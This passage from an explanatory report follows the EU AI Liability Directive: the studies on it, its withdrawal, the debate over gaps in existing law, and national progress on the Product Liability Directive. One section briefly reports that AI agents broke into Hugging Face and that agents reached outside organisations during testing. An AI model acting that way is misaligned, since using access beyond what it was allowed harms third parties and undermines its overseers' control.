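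In a study requested by JURI and published by Parliament's research service on 19 September 2024, Hacker concluded that the EU still needed the AILD, but in a very different form. He had criticised the proposal before, so the study does not independently support his earlier criticism. Hacker (2024) wrote in *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* that the Commission had examined too few options and cut short its cost-benefit analysis, especially for strict liability. According to Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability*, the neglected options included strict liability with a cap on compensation and a wider range of presumptions of negligence.

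The study recommended extending the AILD to general-purpose AI, which can perform many different tasks, and to other "high-impact" systems. According to Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*, the study also recommended that the law cover prohibited uses of AI. It also discussed combining strict and fault-based liability. Hacker had set out one such combination in his earlier paper. Strict liability would apply to high-risk systems that should not harm anyone when they work properly, such as medical AI. Only rebuttable presumptions would apply to systems that put some people at a disadvantage by design, such as credit scoring, because under strict liability a lender might owe compensation to everyone it correctly turned down.

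The study's most far-reaching recommendation, covered in Inside Privacy's *The EU Considers Changing the EU AI Liability Directive*, was to replace the AILD with a regulation on liability for all software. This would reduce differences between countries and remove the need to decide whether a program counts as AI. But it would intrude much further into national civil law than the AILD and overlap more with the PLD. Hacker had conceded in his earlier paper that a single regulation was politically unlikely, because most member states wanted to keep their own liability systems.

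## Why the Commission withdrew the proposal and what remains

JURI discussed Hacker's study at a hearing on the AILD on 30 January 2025. Voss was still planning to get the directive through Parliament. Twelve days later, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Botoş had left Parliament in July 2024.

### From Voss's timetable to the withdrawal

Voss's assistant, Kai Zenner, published a draft timetable on 21 January, according to Agence Europe's *Timetable for AI liability directive coming into focus*. Under this timetable, Voss would open a six-week consultation on 3 February and present his draft report on 4 June. Parliament's *AI liability directive* lists the planned votes as January 2026 in JURI and February 2026 in the full Parliament. Member states would then have had two years to pass their own rules, so injured people probably could not have relied on the AILD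 before 2028, even if governments had agreed to it at once.

IMCO, which had to give JURI an opinion, debated the proposal on 28 January. Kosma Złotowski, who was drafting that opinion and had also objected to Parliament's version of the PLD, announced that he rejected the proposal. Svenja Hahn, a German member of the liberal Renew group, called it "profoundly unnecessary and even problematic", according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. The Social Democrats and the radical left supported it. Voss also defended it but said he would consider dropping it if it brought no added value for businesses, consumers or member states.

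The Commission adopted its 2025 work programme on 11 February and presented it to Parliament the next day. In the annex, it listed the AILD for withdrawal because there was "no foreseeable agreement", and said it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said the Commission might still keep a proposal if Parliament and the Council promised to do extensive work on it, as Kroet reported in *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*.

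Parliament was divided over the AILD. In IMCO, Voss's own group, the EPP, opposed it along with the Renew and Patriots groups, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had helped lead the negotiations on the AI Act, asked the Commission to include an updated AILD in a package of digital reforms due at the end of the year (Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*). But in May, IMCO published an opinion that called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked JURI to propose rejecting it.

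The European Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, in notice C/2025/5423 of the EU's Official Journal. On 3 December, the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee (JURI) rejected a proposal to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

### Why the Commission gave up

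The Commission's official reason for the withdrawal was deadlock, and many governments did have doubts. In mid-2024, Linklaters' *EU AI Liability Directive on hold* described both Parliament and the Council as sceptical. Hungary paused the file for a time while chairing the Council in the second half of that year, and MLex's *Timeline of EU’s AI Liability Directive takes shape* described the file as "languishing in the Council". Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament in October 2026 that there had been "a big reluctance by the Council to take this forward", as Soares (2026) reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*.

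However, Parliament and the Council had never started negotiating. National governments had held only preliminary discussions, Parliament had not adopted a position, and much of the delay came from waiting for the AI Act. Poland, which took over the Council's chair in January 2025, wanted to continue. The Commission was predicting a deadlock, probably correctly, given the split in Parliament and the doubts among governments.

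The Commission also wanted fewer and simpler rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told JURI in April 2025 that the EU should fully implement the AI Act and simplify its existing digital laws before proposing new ones. That would have been a reason to withdraw the AILD even if governments had been ready to agree on it.

AmCham EU, which represents American companies in Europe, had joined other industry associations in calling for the withdrawal, arguing that the PLD already covered AI and that overlapping rules would hinder innovation (AmCham EU's *Industry calls for the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*). Voss told the IAPP that the Commission had "caved" to lobbyists for big technology companies. It is hard to tell how much difference the lobbying made, because the Commission was already trying to cut red tape across many areas of law.

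A third explanation is pressure from the United States. Vice President JD Vance criticised the EU's digital rules at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February, the day the Commission adopted its work programme. Datta and Hartmann (2025) noted the sequence in *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation*. But the speech is unlikely to have caused the withdrawal, since the Commission does not write its annual programme in a day and the doubts about the AILD were older. American officials could have pressed the Commission before the summit, but the timing of the speech is not evidence that they did.

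### Was existing law enough?

Voss called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" and warned of a "Wild West approach to AI liability" in which a patchwork of 27 national legal systems would suffocate European startups. Kroet reports in *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules* that Virkkunen replied that the AILD would not have produced uniform rules either, because member states implement directives in different ways, and said she preferred regulations. She is right about the AILD, which set only minimum requirements and left the meaning of fault to each country. But this is a better argument for replacing the directive with a regulation than for having no EU law on the subject.

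Peter Craddock, a lawyer at Keller and Heckman, told the IAPP that victims of AI discrimination still had legal remedies and that differences between national laws did not usually lead to "massive differences in terms of outcome". If he is right, these differences may cost companies more in legal advice than they cost injured people in lost compensation.

Hahn went further and said existing law would cover every known case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, disagreed. In *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* (2025), he gave examples of harm that he thought the PLD would miss, including damage to professional tools and harm from a system that works properly but is managed badly. These are real gaps. His example of a company that fails to instruct users adequately is weaker, because courts consider the instructions when they decide whether a product is defective.

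National fault law can apply to all of Lagodinsky's examples, so Hahn was largely right that people have some legal basis for a claim. But they may lack evidence, or have too little money at stake to justify paying for it. Zenner, writing in a personal capacity for CEPA, a think tank, argued that claims over discrimination, damaged reputations and automated decisions are usually small and hard to prove. The lack of known cases therefore does little to show that the law works, since people who cannot get evidence seldom sue. Civil society and consumer groups also wrote to Virkkunen in April 2025 to ask for new rules to fill "legal gaps".

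Zenner also worried that large AI developers would use contracts to shift liability onto the small firms that build on their models. The AILD would not have solved this, because it did not cover contractual claims or regulate contract terms. In Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* (2025), he suggested going beyond the directive by banning unfair contract terms and making the companies that contribute to an AI system jointly liable. He did not think liability rules would burden companies much, because they apply only after harm occurs and set no design requirements. Companies would probably need insurance, but he cited a Commission figure that 85% of products and services in the EU's internal market were already insured.

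Złotowski wanted to see the full effect of the PLD before adding another law. Waiting would have reduced the risk of overlap, but the first cases under the new PLD may take years. They will also provide little evidence about claims against employers or hospitals that use AI badly, because the PLD does not cover those claims.

Virkkunen's argument for implementing the AI Act first looks stronger now than it did in April 2025. The AILD's rules for high-risk systems depended on AI Act duties that the EU has since postponed. On Voss's timetable, national rules under the AILD would have taken effect at about the same time as those duties. People harmed by AI in 2026 have therefore lost little through the withdrawal, but it will matter more from 2028.

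### The July 2025 study

JURI had also commissioned a study from Andrea Bertolini, a professor of private law. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025) appeared between the Commission's announcement and the formal withdrawal. Bertolini argued that the question of "legal gaps" was misleading. General liability law can adapt to almost any new kind of harm, but this makes the law less predictable, and countries adapt it in different ways. Germany had already passed a law on automated driving, and Italy was considering one on AI. Bertolini expected such laws to become harder to replace with a common European rule over time.

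He thought the new PLD kept the main weaknesses of the old one. The claimant must still show a defect, meaning a lack of safety, so a system that is safe but performs badly does not qualify. The development risk defence remains. The PLD also excludes damage to the defective product itself, which may be the largest loss when an expensive autonomous machine crashes. The disclosure rules and presumptions help with proof but do not remove these limits.

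Bertolini also criticized the AILD because claimants would have had to prove a great deal to benefit from its presumption, which covered only one part of the causal chain. He thought its idea of fault as a breach of specific AI duties would fit badly with areas such as medical malpractice, where courts look closely at how the doctor behaved. He expected courts to turn to more familiar national rules and largely ignore the directive.

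He compared four options:

- Withdrawing the AILD would leave each country to find its own solution.
- Adopting it unchanged would be even worse, because it would have similar drawbacks and also get in the way of a better law.
- Rewriting it as a clear fault-based rule for high-risk AI would be an improvement.
- Replacing it with strict liability for high-risk AI, preferably in a regulation, would be best.

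Voss could therefore cite the study's arguments for an EU law, and the Commission those against the AILD as drafted.

Under Bertolini's preferred option, injured people would claim from a single operator, the company that controls the AI system and profits from its use. For example, if a hospital's diagnostic system misread a scan and harmed a patient, the patient would have to prove only the harm and that the system had caused it. The hospital, if it was the operator, would pay and could then try to recover the money from the system's developer. Bertolini thought operators could investigate accidents more easily than individual victims could, and could spread the cost through insurance and prices.

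According to Inside Privacy, the operator could not escape liability by showing that it had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. It would have a defence if the harm was due to force majeure, meaning extraordinary events outside its control, and possibly if the injured person had been reckless. Compensation would be uncapped and would include damage to the AI system itself.

The idea of a single operator is less simple in practice. Bertolini suggested that the law could instead use the AI Act's categories of provider and deployer, in which case either or both might be liable, depending on their involvement. This would fit the AI Act better, but it could bring back the question of whom to sue. A small clinic might also have to compensate a patient first and then pursue a much larger software company under a contract the company wrote.

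Hacker's objection to strict liability for credit scoring also applies to Bertolini's model. A law based on that model would need to define harm narrowly enough to exclude justified refusals of credit. Insurers might also struggle to price cover without an upper limit on compensation. The study did not persuade the Commission to propose strict liability.

### AI agents and the debate of October 2026

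In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), the Commission began looking into incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached outside organisations during testing. At a summit in Dublin that October, Virkkunen maintained that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

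Many members of Parliament disagreed. In a debate on 22 October, Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Social Democrat, called the withdrawal of the AILD "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the law back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, told the Commission to "stop scrapping rules to please" President Trump. According to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), she wanted a liability act that would also cover the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act and needed less regulation. But as Benifei had told Tech Policy Press, fines under the AI Act do not compensate anyone.

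The PLD would be of little use to a European company that suffered a similar attack. Businesses cannot claim under it, and it does not cover a system that its developer has not yet put on the market or into service. The AILD would have allowed claims by businesses, but the company would still have had to prove that the developer was at fault, and it could have demanded the developer's records only if the system was high-risk. A law that dealt properly with such attacks would have to go further than the AILD.

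Síkela defended the withdrawal in the October debate, saying the AI Act and the PLD already covered certain aspects of liability. Members were still asking the Commission for a proposal twenty months after it had promised to consider another approach.

### Which countries are ready for the Product Liability Directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the PLD into national law. Products that reached the market before that date stay under the 1985 rules, even if they injure someone years from now. The table below shows how far each country had got by August, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

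| Progress by August 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps but no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's parliament has since passed its law, as the governing coalition announced in *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the German rules will cover apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December. Several other countries planned to adopt their laws in the autumn, but some will almost certainly be late. If a country misses the deadline, the Commission can then begin the procedure for taking it to the EU's Court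 of Justice.

Romania, Botoş's own country, had not published a draft by August. It still relies on a 2004 law that implements the 1985 directive, according to Legal 500's *Romania Product Liability*. That law already imposes strict liability but lacks the new presumptions. If Romania is late, its courts will have to interpret the old law in line with the new directive as far as they can. An injured person cannot normally enforce a directive directly against a private company, but may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

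The rules will also differ somewhat between countries that meet the deadline. Finland plans to keep excluding the development risk defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany allows it except for genetically engineered products. Finland and Sweden have also worded the rule on "excessive difficulties" in a way that may make it easier for claimants to use. Reed Smith's lawyers question whether the directive permits this, and courts may have to decide. The European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive*.

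### Claims outside the Product Liability Directive

The PLD is now the main EU tool for compensating people harmed by AI, in that it gives them a broader right to damages for physical injury and damaged property than any other EU law. But it leaves other claims intact, and those matter more for many kinds of harm. Fault-based claims over AI now depend on national law (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The pedestrian hit by the hotel's minibus can still sue the hotel, but she has to prove the link between the attendant's mistake and the software's failure under her own country's rules.

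The boundary between the PLD and national law is not always clear. Denmark wants to keep a rule under which a distributor must prove that it did not make a defective product dangerous. It relies on Article 2(4)(b) of the PLD, which preserves claims on grounds other than a defect. However, the Danish rule requires the injured person to prove a defect first, so a distributor could argue that the PLD does not allow the rule.

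People can also claim under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation for damage caused by a breach of its rules on personal data. Unlike the PLD, it covers purely financial loss and distress. It could help the rejected job applicant, because it restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects and entitles her to meaningful information about the logic behind them. This partly makes up for the loss of the AILD's disclosure rule, although she would still have to prove a breach of data protection law and that it caused her damage.

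A business, such as the restaurant with the failed freezers, has no such claim over its own losses, because the regulation protects only individuals.
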